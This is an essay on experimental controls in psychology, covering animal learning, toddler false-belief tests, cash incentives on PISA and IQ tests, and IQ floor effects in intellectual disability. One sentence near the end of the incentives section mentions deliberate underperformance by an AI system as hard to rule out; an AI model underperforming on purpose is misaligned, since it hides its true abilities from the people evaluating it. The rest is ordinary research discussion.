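M. E. Bitterman's *Toward a Comparative Psychology of Learning* (1960) describes a general method for deciding such cases, which he called control by systematic variation. A researcher can't make a fish as hungry as a rat, because nobody knows what equal hunger would mean for the two. But she can test both animals at many levels of hunger. If the fish does worse than the rat at every level, hunger doesn't explain the difference. She can then do the same with the reward, the size of the apparatus and anything else that might matter. Each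 factor that she varies without closing the gap leaves fewer explanations for it other than a difference in ability.

In the review by Loyant and colleagues, great apes did better than other primates on every task that allowed a comparison, from the easy ones to the harder swing door. Monkeys also have hands, so a test that favours animals with hands shouldn't give apes much advantage over them. The experiments didn't deliberately vary the conditions, and captive apes may have more practice at being tested. Still, a gap that appears on both easy and hard tests is far better evidence of a difference in ability than one that depends on a single task.

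A systematic set of changes to the A-not-B test for elephants would begin with the role of the experimenter's hand. The table lists the predicted behaviour of two kinds of elephant in three versions of the test.

| Version of the test | Elephant that doesn't follow the hand | Elephant that can't drop the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Food goes under a random cup, with no earlier finds at A | Right about one time in three | Nearly always right |
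| Food moves to B after several finds at A | Mostly goes to A | Mostly goes to A |
| The same, after training to follow a hand | Mostly right | Mostly goes to A |

The standard test is the only version in which the two elephants behave alike. The version with a random cup is a positive control, and an elephant that fails it shouldn't go on to the standard test until it has had some training. The researcher would also have to keep the elephant from finding the fruit by smell, for instance by putting fruit it can't reach under all the cups.

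She could then vary the rest of the test. A machine could move the food instead of a person, or a sound could mark its new place, which would suit an animal with good hearing. She could also try different foods and give each elephant ten trials instead of one. If elephants followed the food easily in every control but still kept going back to A, while apes under the same range of conditions did not, the original verdict on elephants would have been right.

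## Toddlers and the false-belief test

Most children under four give the wrong answer to a simple question about another person's false belief. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether these children don't understand that beliefs can be false, or do understand but fail because of how the question is asked. The question comes from research on theory of mind, the ability to predict and explain people's actions from what they want, know and believe.

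In the original test, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a drawer. Maxi comes back, and the experimenter asks the child being tested where Maxi will look for it. Four- and five-year-olds often choose the cupboard, but most three-year-olds choose the drawer.

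Maxi's belief has to be false for the test to work. If he had watched his mother move the chocolate, a child could answer correctly by saying where it is, without thinking about Maxi's mind at all.

If the test were just too hard, children would guess and be right about half the time. Three-year-olds do worse than that, so something must be drawing them to the drawer, where the chocolate is. They may assume that people look for things where those things really are, or they may know what Maxi thinks but be unable to stop themselves from naming the drawer.

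### What else the child has to do

To answer correctly, a child has to follow the story, remember where Maxi left the chocolate, and understand the question. If she hears "Where will Maxi look?" as "Where should Maxi look?", she will sensibly say the drawer. She also has to resist giving the chocolate's real location, much as an animal in the A-not-B task has to resist a habit, and then produce an answer. Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon (2016) argue in *Two-and-a-half-year-olds succeed at a traditional false-belief task* that a toddler may fail because she can't do one of these things or because she can't do them all at once.

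Children aged three to six who do well on false-belief tests also tend to do well on tests of inhibition, such as saying "day" when shown a picture of the moon. This may mean that children need self-control to express an understanding they already have. But they might also need it to develop that understanding, which would produce the same correlation.

Experimenters usually add control questions, such as "Where is the chocolate really?" and "Where did Maxi put it?" Even the youngest children typically do reasonably well on these, according to Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, so most of them have followed the story. The second question is more useful because the right answer is the cupboard, which is now empty. A child who gets it right can name a place where the chocolate isn't, at least when the question is about the past. The child may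 still find it harder to avoid answering "the drawer", where the chocolate really is, when someone is about to search for it.

### Infants who watch a hand

An experimenter can avoid most of these demands by timing how long infants watch an event instead of asking them questions, since infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. In *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) used this method with 56 infants.

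Each infant saw a woman play with a toy slice of watermelon and hide it in a green box that faced a yellow one. In two more trials she reached into the green box. The next step differed across four conditions. In one, the toy moved to the yellow box while closed doors blocked the woman's view, so she should have thought it was still in the green one. In another, she watched it move to the yellow box but missed its return to the green one. In the other two, she saw everything that happened and had a true belief about where the toy was. Finally, she reached into one of the boxes and paused.

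In all four conditions, the infants looked longer when she reached into the box where she had no reason to expect the toy. The pattern was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001, and p < 0.0004 for the two false-belief conditions alone), although only seven infants saw each combination of condition and final reach. Onishi and Baillargeon left out another 14 infants, four of them because their looking times were extreme.

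The infants can't simply have expected the woman to reach for the toy's real location or to repeat her earlier reaches, because neither expectation would produce this pattern across all four conditions. But they could have used the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Onishi and Baillargeon point out that even this rule requires an infant to distinguish what the woman has seen from what the infant has seen.

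They prefer to credit the infants with an understanding of belief, partly because they assume that children are born with a system for interpreting other people's minds. That assumption takes for granted much of what is in dispute. Their better reason comes from experiments they had presented at conferences, in which infants predicted where a person would search even when she hadn't seen the toy disappear and had to infer its location from clues, some of them misleading. An infant who knew only the rule that people search where they last saw things could not have predicted where she would look.

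### A spoken test that two-year-olds pass

Setoh and colleagues kept the spoken question and reduced the other demands. Toddlers of about two and a half sat on a parent's lap and heard a story from a picture book. In the story, Emma finds an apple in one of two containers, moves it to the other and goes out to play. Her brother Ethan finds the apple and takes it away, and then Emma comes back. The child then saw pictures of the two containers, and the experimenter asked, "Where will Emma look for her apple?"

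Because the child doesn't know where the apple has gone, she feels little or no pull towards answering with its real location. Earlier researchers had tried this change, and it had typically raised the youngest children's scores only to chance. In *Can processing demands explain toddlers' performance in false-belief tasks?*, a letter about the study, Rubio-Fernández, Jara-Ettinger and Gibson (2017) cite tests of this kind as a challenge to the whole explanation. If toddlers failed only because they couldn't hold back the real location, taking the apple away should have been enough for them to pass.

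Setoh and colleagues suspected that producing an answer was still too hard for the toddlers, so they added practice. Twice during the story, the child saw two pictures and had to point to one. One pair showed an apple and a banana, with the question "Where is Emma's apple?" These questions don't involve anyone's beliefs. The researchers then varied the practice and, in a final experiment, what Ethan did with the apple.

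| Practice during the story | What Ethan does | Toddlers who chose the container where Emma left the apple |
|---|---|---|
| Two questions, two pictures each | Takes the apple away | 25 of 32 (78%) |
| Two questions, one picture each | Takes the apple away | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| One question | Takes the apple away | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| No questions | Takes the apple away | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Two questions, two pictures each | Moves it to the other container | 7 of 32 (22%) |

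The 78% success rate is reliably above chance (p = 0.001), but fewer than 78% of the toddlers may have understood. If 18 of the 32 understood and the other 14 guessed, about 25 (78%) would have chosen correctly.

The evidence that practice made the difference is weaker than the evidence that Ethan's action did. The gap between 78% and 59% could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.18). It comes entirely from the younger half of the toddlers, of whom 13 of 16 passed after practice with two pictures and 6 of 16 after practice with one. The older half did equally well with either. Setoh and colleagues attribute this to younger toddlers needing practice that more closely resembles the test, which is plausible but would need a new sample to confirm. They also excluded 24 toddlers who never pointed in either the practice or the test, and these may have been the children who found the demands hardest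 to meet.

A bigger problem is that a toddler can pass without thinking about Emma's beliefs. Suppose the toddler just points to the last place she knows the apple was. When Ethan takes the apple away, that is the container where Emma left it, so the toddler passes. When he moves it to the other container, the toddler points there and fails. The same habit predicts both the 78% and the 22%. Practice would help this toddler as much as it would help one who was thinking about Emma's beliefs, because both have to understand the question and choose a picture.

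### The age trend

Wellman and colleagues had already looked for signs of hidden understanding across the literature. They combined 591 conditions from 178 studies available by January 1998. Some experimenters had presented the move as a deliberate trick on Maxi, and others had made his belief more obvious or the real location less obvious.

Easier versions of the test raised scores, but scores still rose with age. Across countries and versions of the test, children went from below chance to above it during the preschool years. A model with age, country and four features of the task accounted for 55% of the variation in scores. If three-year-olds had the same understanding as five-year-olds and only the test's demands held them back, they should have caught up on the easier versions. The gap persisted even though any ceiling on the older children's scores would have narrowed it, which strengthens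 the case against that explanation.

The meta-analysis can't rule out an effect of task demands that no study had yet removed. Memory, language and self-control all improve between three and five, so older children could still do better on a test that removed only some of the demands on these abilities. But anyone who uses this argument to defend an early understanding of false belief has to say in advance which demand makes younger children fail, or no result could count against them. Setoh and colleagues did this when they predicted that practice would help toddlers only if the apple was gone.

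*Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* (Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 230 children aged three to six. The younger children were as likely to pass as the older ones when they didn't have to overcome the curse of knowledge, which is the tendency to let what you know affect your judgement of what a less informed person thinks.

Early understanding predicts this, but it matters how an experimenter reduces the curse of knowledge. If she hides the true state of affairs from the child, the child no longer has to compare a belief with a fact that contradicts it. Wellman and colleagues excluded conditions in which the facts were completely unknown, because nobody could tell whether the character's belief was false.

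### Failed replications

Many later studies of toddlers measured anticipatory looking, using a camera or eye-tracker to record where a child looks just before a person acts. In an influential 2007 experiment by Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra, 25-month-olds looked towards the place where a person would reach if acting on a false belief.

Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to replicate this result, first with 48 two- to three-year-olds and then with 78 toddlers aged 25 months. Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave 66 two-year-olds four kinds of infant test, and the results of the anticipatory-looking and interactive tests did not replicate. *Eighteen-month-olds' memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task* reports that only 7 of 22 infants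 looked first to the place that matched the actor's false belief.

The most careful replication attempt used the original films and included two of the original researchers. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 toddlers and found no evidence that they anticipated the person's action. Only about half looked to where she was about to act. In several of the other failed replications, toddlers also did not reliably anticipate the action, even in the introductory trials, where nobody had a false belief.

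The toddlers failed the introductory trials, which work as a positive control, so their later failure is weak evidence about whether they understand beliefs. Kampis and colleagues conclude that the 2007 experiment can no longer serve as evidence that infants have a theory of mind, but they leave open whether infants have one. The original success is also hard to trust if the test doesn't reliably get toddlers to predict even a simple action.

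Some evidence that toddlers understand false beliefs comes from other methods. *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) reports that toddlers judge people by what they meant to do, even when a false belief about a toy's location stops their action from turning out well. The study measures whom toddlers prefer, so the result doesn't depend on their looking at the right place at the right moment. But toddlers might still form these preferences by tracking what each person had seen, without understanding what that person believed.

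### ManyBabies 2

ManyBabies 2, a collaboration between laboratories that includes researchers from both successful and failed replications, ran the largest study so far. It first tested something simpler than false belief, whether toddlers distinguish between someone who knows where a thing is and someone who doesn't. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. A journal had accepted the design in principle before data collection began, but the 2025 manuscript with the results was still under review. Zimmer (2025) reprints the manuscript in full in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*.

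The participants watched an animated chase in which one character runs through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, comes out of one of the two lower exits and hides in the box beside it. The chaser follows, and while it is out of sight in the tunnel, the researchers record how long the viewer looks at each exit. After four such trials, the fleeing character hides in one box and then moves to the other. The chaser either sees all of this or is away the whole time. A viewer who takes the chaser's knowledge into account should look more at the exit near the hidden character when the chaser saw the move than when it was away.

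Adults looked at that exit more when the chaser knew (about 58% of their looking, as estimated by the statistical model) than when it didn't (38%). Toddlers looked at it less when the chaser knew (56%) than when it didn't (66%). The toddlers' difference was probably not a fluke, because the data were about 21 times as likely under a model with a difference as under one without. Their first looks differed in the same direction, but the evidence for that was weak.

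Nobody had predicted this result. Toddlers might look towards the hidden character simply because they want to see it again. That would explain why both figures are above 50%, but not why the figure is higher when the chaser has been away. The chaser was also away for longer in that condition, which the researchers had accepted because an equally long absence in the other condition would have left a stretch of film with nothing happening.

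In the introductory trials, toddlers looked towards the correct exit more often than chance, which was an improvement on earlier studies. But their rate of correct looking fell from roughly three quarters on the first trial to 62% on the fourth, while adults' rose from about half to 76%. The toddlers may have been losing interest just as the real test began. These trials are also an imperfect positive control, because a toddler who only wants to see the hidden character again will pass them without predicting what the chaser will do.

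The team had written in advance that a negative result wouldn't justify a firm conclusion, because the story has more steps than a test of knowledge needs. Other evidence suggests that toddlers notice what people know. *18-month-olds tailor communication to others' knowledge, new study finds* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment in which infants adjusted their pointing to give a partner information that the partner lacked.

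### Tests that a shortcut can't pass

Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) point out that children could pass some of the infant tests by tracking only whether a person is knowledgeable or ignorant, without understanding false beliefs. Suppose a toddler expects anyone who didn't see the object being moved to look in the wrong place. With two boxes, the only wrong place is the one where the person falsely believes the object to be, so the toddler gives the right answer.

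Removing a demand can therefore reveal an understanding that children already had, or it can produce a test that they pass without that understanding. The same risk arises when researchers simplify questions for language models. Researchers can't tell which has happened from success rates on a single easy test, so they need versions in which a child using a shortcut would answer differently from one who understands belief. In the table, Emma always puts her apple in a bowl and leaves the room, and the columns show where toddlers with different ways of thinking would expect her to look.

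| What Ethan does while Emma is away | Tracks Emma's belief | "She looks where she last saw it" | "If she missed the move, she gets it wrong" | "The apple was last here" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the apple to a box | Bowl | Bowl | Bowl | Box |
| Takes the apple away | Bowl | Bowl | Either | Bowl |
| Moves it to a box, then takes it away | Bowl | Bowl | Either | Box |
| Moves it to a box, with an empty basket also there | Bowl | Bowl | Bowl or basket | Box |
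| Leaves it in the bowl, but tells Emma it is in the box | Box | Bowl | Bowl | Bowl |

The picture-book experiments could be changed so that Ethan moves the apple to the box before taking it away. The toddlers would still not know where the apple was, so they would again have no urge to point to its current location that they needed to suppress. But a habit of pointing to the apple's last known place would now lead them to the box, which is the wrong answer. If they still chose the bowl, it would be much harder to explain their success by that habit.

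A false message from Ethan is the best way to rule out that the toddler is just applying the rule that people look where they last saw things. However, it also requires the toddler to understand what Ethan says. A suitable positive control would have Ethan actually move the apple to the box and truthfully tell Emma so. A toddler who fails that version isn't ready for the one with the false message.

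Perner and Ted Ruffman set a similar standard in their reply to Onishi and Baillargeon. They argued that the conclusions from the standard test are warranted only because four-year-olds succeed in many different situations that produce false beliefs. Scott and Baillargeon (2009) responded by testing whether 18-month-olds could attribute a false belief about what an object is, rather than where it is. Their result was positive, but given the replication record for other infant tests, it would be more convincing if independent laboratories repeated it.

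Testing the same children over several years would also help. If toddlers already understand false beliefs, those who pass all five versions at two and a half should pass the standard test when their self-control improves, without learning anything new about beliefs. Adding demands to an easy version should also make children who passed it fail. *Processing Demands Impact 3-Year-Olds' Performance in a Spontaneous-Response Task* reports a similar effect in a test that required no answer. If toddlers are using shortcuts instead, they should keep failing versions where their shortcut gives the wrong answer, however simple the story is and however much they practise.

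## Students paid to try harder

A student who can solve a maths problem may not bother if nothing depends on the answer. Researchers can find out how much this matters by paying some test-takers, chosen at random, for doing well. If the paid group scores higher, the unpaid group could have done better than it did.

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) is an obvious place to look for low effort. Governments take its rankings seriously, but the 15-year-olds tested don't see their own scores, according to The Hechinger Report. In 2012, Shanghai came first in maths out of 65 countries and economies, and the United States came 36th.

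In *Measuring Success in Education* (2019), Gneezy, List and colleagues tested whether effort explains part of this gap. They gave 447 students at two American high schools and 656 at four in Shanghai 25 minutes to answer 25 maths questions from old PISA tests. Just before the start, about half of the students in each country got an envelope of cash. The Americans got 25 one-dollar bills and were told that the money was theirs, but that they would lose a dollar for every question they got wrong or left blank. The Shanghai students got 90 yuan, an amount based on Big Mac prices in the two countries, and stood to lose 3.6 yuan for each wrong or blank answer.

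The students had no warning of the payment, so it could change only how hard they worked on the test. If they had known about it a week earlier, they could have studied, and a higher score might have meant that they had learned more maths.

Unpaid American students got 10.2 questions right on average, and payment raised this by 1.4 to 1.6 questions, depending on the statistical adjustments. Unpaid students in Shanghai got 20.5 right, and payment made no detectable difference.

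### More answers, and better ones

In an earlier working paper on the experiment, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2017) also reported what the paid Americans did differently. Unpaid students answered most of the first half of the test, then left more and more questions blank. Payment raised the share of questions that students attempted in the second half by about 10 percentage points and had no real effect on the first half.

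The paid students seem to have thought harder as well as answering more questions, because the share of their answers that were right rose by about 4 percentage points. If they had only filled the blanks with random guesses, which scored no worse than blanks, that share would probably have fallen.

Payment barely raised the scores of the weakest students. Those whose earlier exam results and background predicted a score below about 11 attempted more questions, like everyone else, but got few more right. They probably didn't know the maths, which payment couldn't change during a 25-minute test. The test was too hard for these students, whereas many of those nearer the American average had been scoring below what they could do.

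### An unfair comparison on an identical test

Unequal effort can create a gap between two groups even if they take the same test under the same conditions. Suppose the pupils in two classes would all get 15 out of 25 if they tried throughout. In one class, they all try throughout, so the average is 15. In the other, 30% give up after question 15 and get only 9 right, so the average drops to 13.2.

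The more able class can even score lower. If pupils in the second class would get 16 when trying, but 30% of them still gave up after question 15, the class would average 14.1 and seem weaker than the first. The comparison is fair only if both classes lose about the same number of points to low effort.

Gneezy and colleagues estimate that the extra effort they saw would add 22 to 24 points to the American PISA score in maths. In 2012 that would have moved the United States from 36th place to about 19th. They caution that their schools were not a representative sample and that the effect might not carry over fully to the real PISA.

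The estimate also raises only the American score. If students in the 17 countries that the United States would overtake were holding back too, paying everyone would raise their scores as well, and the United States would climb less. Shanghai is the only other place where the experiment has been run. The size of the jump depends as much on how closely the countries in the middle of the table are bunched as on effort. The gap between the American and Shanghai schools in the experiment was 10.3 questions, and the payment closed only about a seventh of it.

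Andreas Schleicher, who runs PISA, told The Hechinger Report that he rejects the conclusion that unpaid tests distort international comparisons. If a ranking combines knowledge of maths with willingness to work hard for no reward, a government can't tell from it which of the two its students lack. One could still reasonably argue that this willingness is worth measuring.

### A retracted meta-analysis

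For over a decade, the best-known evidence that motivation affects test scores came from intelligence tests. *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues, 2011) pooled experiments on 46 samples totalling 2,008 people. Rewards such as money raised scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, or nearly 10 IQ points. The effect was 0.94 in samples with below-average IQ and 0.26 in the rest. It also grew with the size of the reward, from 0.16 for small rewards to 1.63 for large ones.

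Almost a quarter of those people came from a 1978 study by the psychologist Stephen Breuning. A federal investigation later found that he had fabricated results in other work. The journal retracted the 1978 study after another psychologist, Russell Warne, gathered evidence against it and asked for a retraction. Duckworth and her co-authors then repeated their analysis without it and retracted their own paper in May 2025, as Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025) describes.

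Without Breuning's data the effect fell from 0.64 to 0.47, which was still statistically significant. But all four tests for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish studies that find an effect and not those that find none, now pointed to it. Only one of the four had in 2011. Correcting for this bias reduced the effect to 0.16, or 2.4 IQ points, which could no longer be distinguished from zero.

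The larger effect at low IQ is also in doubt. Breuning's study was about pupils in special education classes, so its numbers would have inflated the average for the low-IQ samples in particular.

Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac had found a similarly small effect in 2022. They ran three randomised trials with about 1,200 adults. Payment raised scores by 0.17 standard deviations in the combined results, though the effect was not significant in any single trial. Larger payments worked no better than smaller ones.

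### Why "negligible" and "17 places" can both be right

The American students in the maths experiment gained about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with a sixth for the adults in 2022. These effects differ much less than the conclusions people have drawn from them. A gain of 2 or 3 IQ points is within the margin of error for one person, but a similar gain in a country's average can move the country up many places in a ranking where scores are close together.

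One possible cause of the remaining difference is who took the tests. Gignac (2018) notes that only two of the 46 samples in the retracted meta-analysis were adults. In *A moderate financial incentive can increase effort*, an experiment with 99 adult volunteers, payment raised their reported effort but had no significant effect on their test scores. Adults who volunteer for a study have chosen to be there, unlike teenagers whose school has signed them up.

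The length of the test may matter too. Payment raised the Americans' chance of a right answer by about 3 percentage points in the first half of the maths test and 8 points in the second. It may make less difference in a three-minute test, where students have little time to get bored.

A low starting score can make the effect of payment larger or smaller. Weaker students have more room to improve, but only if they are able to answer some of the questions they missed. An intelligence test usually starts with easy questions, so a bored child with a low score may well have skipped some that she could do. On a maths test where a student can't do most of the questions, trying harder won't help much.

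A small average gain can also come from a large effect on a few people. In *The Impact of Motivation on IQ*, Warne (2025) argues that unmotivated test-takers are no threat to the validity of IQ scores. He is chief scientist at a company that sells an online IQ test, but the estimates he relies on are the best available. However, they are averages. If nine people in ten were already doing their best and payment raised the tenth person's score by 24 IQ points, the average gain would be only 2.4. So these studies are reassuring about the average score of a group of adults, but much less so about one adult's surprisingly low score.

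### Signs of low effort

Experimenters often look for signs of low effort in the answers themselves. For example, a student who answers a long word problem in three seconds can't have read it. But every such sign has other possible causes.

| Sign | What else could cause it |
|---|---|
| Very fast answers | The student can see that she won't be able to do the question |
| Blank answers | She doesn't know the answer, or works too slowly to get there |
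| More mistakes towards the end | She finds it hard to concentrate for long |
| She says afterwards that she didn't try | She thinks she did badly |

PISA is well suited to measuring decline in performance over a test, because different students get the same questions in a different order. Gneezy and colleagues used this to separate the effect of a question's position from that of its difficulty. In the 2009 data, American students were about 6 percentage points less likely to answer a question correctly when it came at the end of the test than at the start. This shows that something other than knowledge lowered their scores, but it could have been tiredness rather than indifference.

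Asking people how hard they tried is even less reliable. In *Is Trying Harder Enough?*, Bates (2025) asked 393 adults how hard they would try on a short reasoning test, then asked them afterwards how hard they had tried. Their scores correlated at 0.24 with the effort they reported afterwards, but at only 0.03 with the effort they had said they would make. People who felt they had done well probably concluded that they had tried hard.

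Outside observers may make a similar mistake. In the part of Duckworth and colleagues' paper that the reanalysis didn't affect, trained observers watched 15 minutes of video of each of 251 boys taking an intelligence test. Boys who seemed more motivated had higher IQs and did better later in life. Intelligence explained 5.0% of the differences in employment, but only 1.6% after allowing for motivation. But a boy who finds the questions too hard may slump in his chair and look as if he doesn't care, so some of what the observers rated as motivation could have been ability.

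Choosing at random which students to pay avoids this problem because the paid and unpaid groups have the same ability on average, so any difference between their scores must come from the payment or from luck. However, this method measures the effect on a group and can't identify which students were holding back. To check an individual, a tester could put a few very easy questions near the end as a positive control. A student who has time to answer them but leaves them blank has probably stopped trying, so her other blanks are weak evidence that she didn't know the answers.

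### When payment changes nothing

If payment doesn't raise scores, the students may have been trying their hardest already, or the payment may have been too small or of the wrong kind to make them try harder. Gneezy and colleagues favour the first explanation for the Shanghai students. Even without payment, these students attempted nearly all of the questions, including the last few, which supports that explanation.

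Money may also have been a weaker motivator there. *The motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives is stronger in WEIRD cultures* (Medvedev, Davenport and colleagues, 2024) states its finding in its title, where WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. If that applies to Shanghai, a student who didn't try harder for 90 yuan might still have done so for praise or for the honour of her school.

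A ceiling could have hidden part of an effect too. We can estimate roughly how much by applying the logistic model to one average student per country, facing 25 equally hard questions. A boost worth 1.4 questions to an American scoring 10.2 would be worth only about three quarters of a question to a Shanghai student scoring 20.5. Gneezy (2018), the registry entry for the experiment, puts the smallest gain the Shanghai sample could reliably detect at about one question. However, the ceiling is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the actual estimates were even lower than three quarters of a question, at 0.07 for boys and −0.41 for girls.

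An earlier result for the boys shows that a small sample can mislead. After testing only 280 students in Shanghai, Gneezy and colleagues found that payment seemed to raise the boys' scores by 1.13 questions, and they suggested that boys in particular lack motivation on such tests. The gain disappeared when they added more students.

Bates's later experiments are a better example of an incentive that may have been too weak. He offered half of a group of 500 adults £2 to beat their first score on a three-minute puzzle test, then repeated the experiment with 1,237 others. In both trials the offer raised the effort people said they would make, but this had no significant effect on their scores. Bates concludes that effort can't raise cognitive performance.

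His larger trial doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The £2 raised intended effort by only 0.17 standard deviations. He estimated that a full standard deviation of extra effort would raise scores by 0.27 standard deviations, or 4 IQ points, with a margin of error from a 1-point loss to a 9-point gain. If the true figure were 4 points, the £2 would have raised scores by less than 1 point, which even a trial of this size could easily miss. People offered money may also say they will try harder, whether or not they do.

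A better experiment would offer several amounts, from nothing up to a sum that nearly everyone would work for, and record unanswered questions and answering times as well as scores. Bitterman recommended the same approach for hunger in animals. If scores stayed the same at every amount, on a test with room to improve, low effort would be a poor explanation for them. The method assumes that the researcher knows what the test-taker wants, which is one reason it is harder to rule out deliberate underperformance by an AI system.

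## Autistic and intellectually disabled children at the bottom of intelligence tests

Two children can give very different answers on an intelligence test and still get the same score, because the published scale has a minimum. Hessl, Nguyen and colleagues (2009), in *A solution to limitations of cognitive testing in children with intellectual disabilities*, give the example of Sam and Joe, two intellectually disabled 15-year-olds. Sam speaks one or two words at a time. When the examiner asks him what a clock is, he says "Time". This is his only correct answer in the vocabulary section, and he earns 1 point. Joe, who can speak in full sentences, earns 16. On the published scale, both get a vocabulary score of 1, the lowest possible, and their IQs are 40 and 42.

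### How answers become an IQ

Sam and Joe took the third edition of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC), which has separate subtests for skills such as vocabulary, arithmetic and copying patterns with blocks. The points a child earns on a subtest are the raw score, which the examiner converts to a scaled score using a table for the child's age. Scaled scores run from 1 to 19, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. The examiner then adds up the scaled scores and converts the total into an IQ, which has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

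The tables come from a sample of 2,200 children, 200 for each year of age. On a bell curve, about one child in 740 falls more than three standard deviations below the average, so a sample of this size would contain about three of them. The lowest scaled score, 1, is three standard deviations below average, and every worse result also counts as 1.

For example, children who have just turned 12 average 39.86 points on the block subtest, with a standard deviation of 9.74. The table converts five raw scores using a straight line, which the published conversion tables follow only roughly.

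| Raw score | Standard deviations from average | Scaled score | Scaled score if the scale had no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.1 | 1 | −2.3 |
| 3 | −3.8 | 1 | −1.4 |
| 10 | −3.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 20 | −2.0 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 40 | 0.0 | 10 | 10.0 |

A child who earns 10 points has copied some patterns correctly, yet she gets the same scaled score as a child who copied none. The subtest was easy enough for their points to differ, and the difference was lost only when those points were converted to scaled scores. A child could improve from 0 to 10 points during a trial of a new treatment without any change in her scaled score.

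### Rescoring children with fragile X syndrome

Fragile X syndrome is the most common inherited cause of intellectual disability. A mutation in a gene on the X chromosome reduces or stops the production of a protein that the brain needs to develop normally. Girls have a second X chromosome, usually with a working copy of the gene, so the condition tends to affect them less.

Hessl and colleagues analysed WISC results from 217 children with the syndrome, aged 6 to 17. Depending on the subtest, between 65% and 94% of the boys had the lowest scaled score, compared with 10% to 31% of the girls. The researchers got permission from the publisher to use the average and standard deviation of the raw scores at each age, which the test manual doesn't contain. They could then calculate how far each child was from the average for her age:

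deviation score = (raw score − average for age) / standard deviation for age

A 12-year-old who earns 3 points on the block subtest gets a deviation score of −3.78 instead of a scaled score of 1.

The new scores revealed differences between skills. On average, the children were about 4.3 standard deviations below the norm in arithmetic but only about 2.1 below it in general knowledge. The new scores also distinguished children whose original scores were identical. John and Max, both 14, each had an IQ of 40 and a scaled score of 1 on every subtest, but John's deviation scores were somewhat lower. He also had less of the missing protein and weaker everyday skills, according to the Vineland Adaptive Behavior Scales, an interview with someone who knows the child well.

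The best evidence that these differences are real is that, across the group, the boys' deviation scores correlated with their everyday skills (0.33 to 0.64, depending on the subtest), even though most of the boys had the same scaled score. If the raw scores at the bottom had been only noise, there would have been little or no correlation.

The study's correlations with everyday skills exaggerate the advantage of deviation scores over ordinary scaled scores. Deviation scores correlated with those skills at 0.58 to 0.80 among all 217 children. Scaled scores correlated at 0.42 to 0.67, but Hessl and colleagues left every child at the floor out of that calculation. Including these children widens the range of ability, which would raise the correlation under almost any scoring method.

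In the whole group, the deviation scores also correlated with the amount of protein at 0.41 to 0.64, but among the boys the correlation was only 0.06 to 0.30. Much of the overall correlation comes from the difference between the sexes, because girls tend to have both more protein and higher scores.

### A fairer comparison

Sansone, Schneider and colleagues (2014), in *Improving IQ measurement in intellectual disabilities using true deviation from population norms*, did the same with a different test, the fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet. Their sample was 311 people with fragile X syndrome or autism, all with IQs below 70 and at least one subtest score at the floor. This time they compared the two kinds of score in the same people, by measuring how much adding the deviation score to the ordinary one improved predictions of a person's results on other measures.

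| Other measure | Variation explained by the ordinary score | With the deviation score added |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday skills | 23% | 26% |
| Vocabulary | 45% | 51% |
| Non-verbal reasoning | 32% | 40% |

These gains are modest, but only 28% of the sample had an IQ at the floor of 40. Ordinary IQ scores already separated the others to some extent, so the average gain probably understates how much the method helps those at the floor, who all have the same ordinary IQ.

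Extending the scale had not removed the floor effect. The Stanford-Binet already had an extended IQ that went down to 10, but 36% of the sample scored exactly 10. Two of them, Alex and Jake, had the same IQ, the same extended IQ and a score of 1 on every subtest, but Alex scored 61 for everyday skills and Jake 32.

*Assessment of Fragile X Syndrome for Clinicians* (Hessl, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2021) reports that the publisher's scoring software now calculates deviation scores whenever someone scores at the floor on a subtest. Researchers also use these scores for other conditions, such as Down syndrome in *Expressive language sampling and outcome measures for treatment trials in fragile X*. For the Wechsler tests, however, the researchers' agreement to use the norms expired and they could not renew it.

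### What a score of −5 means

A deviation score far below the norms measures distance from the average and can't be read as a rank. On a bell curve, about one person in 3.5 million would score at least five standard deviations below average. No publisher tests that many people, so nobody knows how rare a score of −5 is.

The lowest possible score also differs between subtests. A 12-year-old who earns no points on the Wechsler block subtest scores 4.1 standard deviations below average. On the Stanford-Binet's non-verbal reasoning subtest, 10-year-olds average 24.31 points with a standard deviation of 3.37, so a 10-year-old who earns no points scores 7.2 standard deviations below average. A child with no points on either task could therefore seem much worse at reasoning than at copying patterns. *Executive Function in Fragile X Syndrome* cites a score about six standard deviations below average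 as evidence of a clear weakness in verbal working memory. The weakness may well be real, but its apparent size depends partly on how tightly ordinary children's scores cluster on that subtest.

In the 2009 results, 19% of the boys moved up from moderate to mild disability when Hessl and colleagues classified the children by their average deviation score. Removing a floor can only lower a score, so something else must have raised these boys' scores.

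The likely cause is the averaging. Being three standard deviations below average on every subtest is much rarer than being that far below on one, so the Wechsler tables give a child with the lowest scaled score on every subtest an IQ of 40. Hessl and colleagues treated an average deviation of −3 as equivalent to an IQ of 55. This does not change the children's ranking, but a school or clinic that compared such an average with an IQ cut-off could refuse help to a child who qualifies for it.

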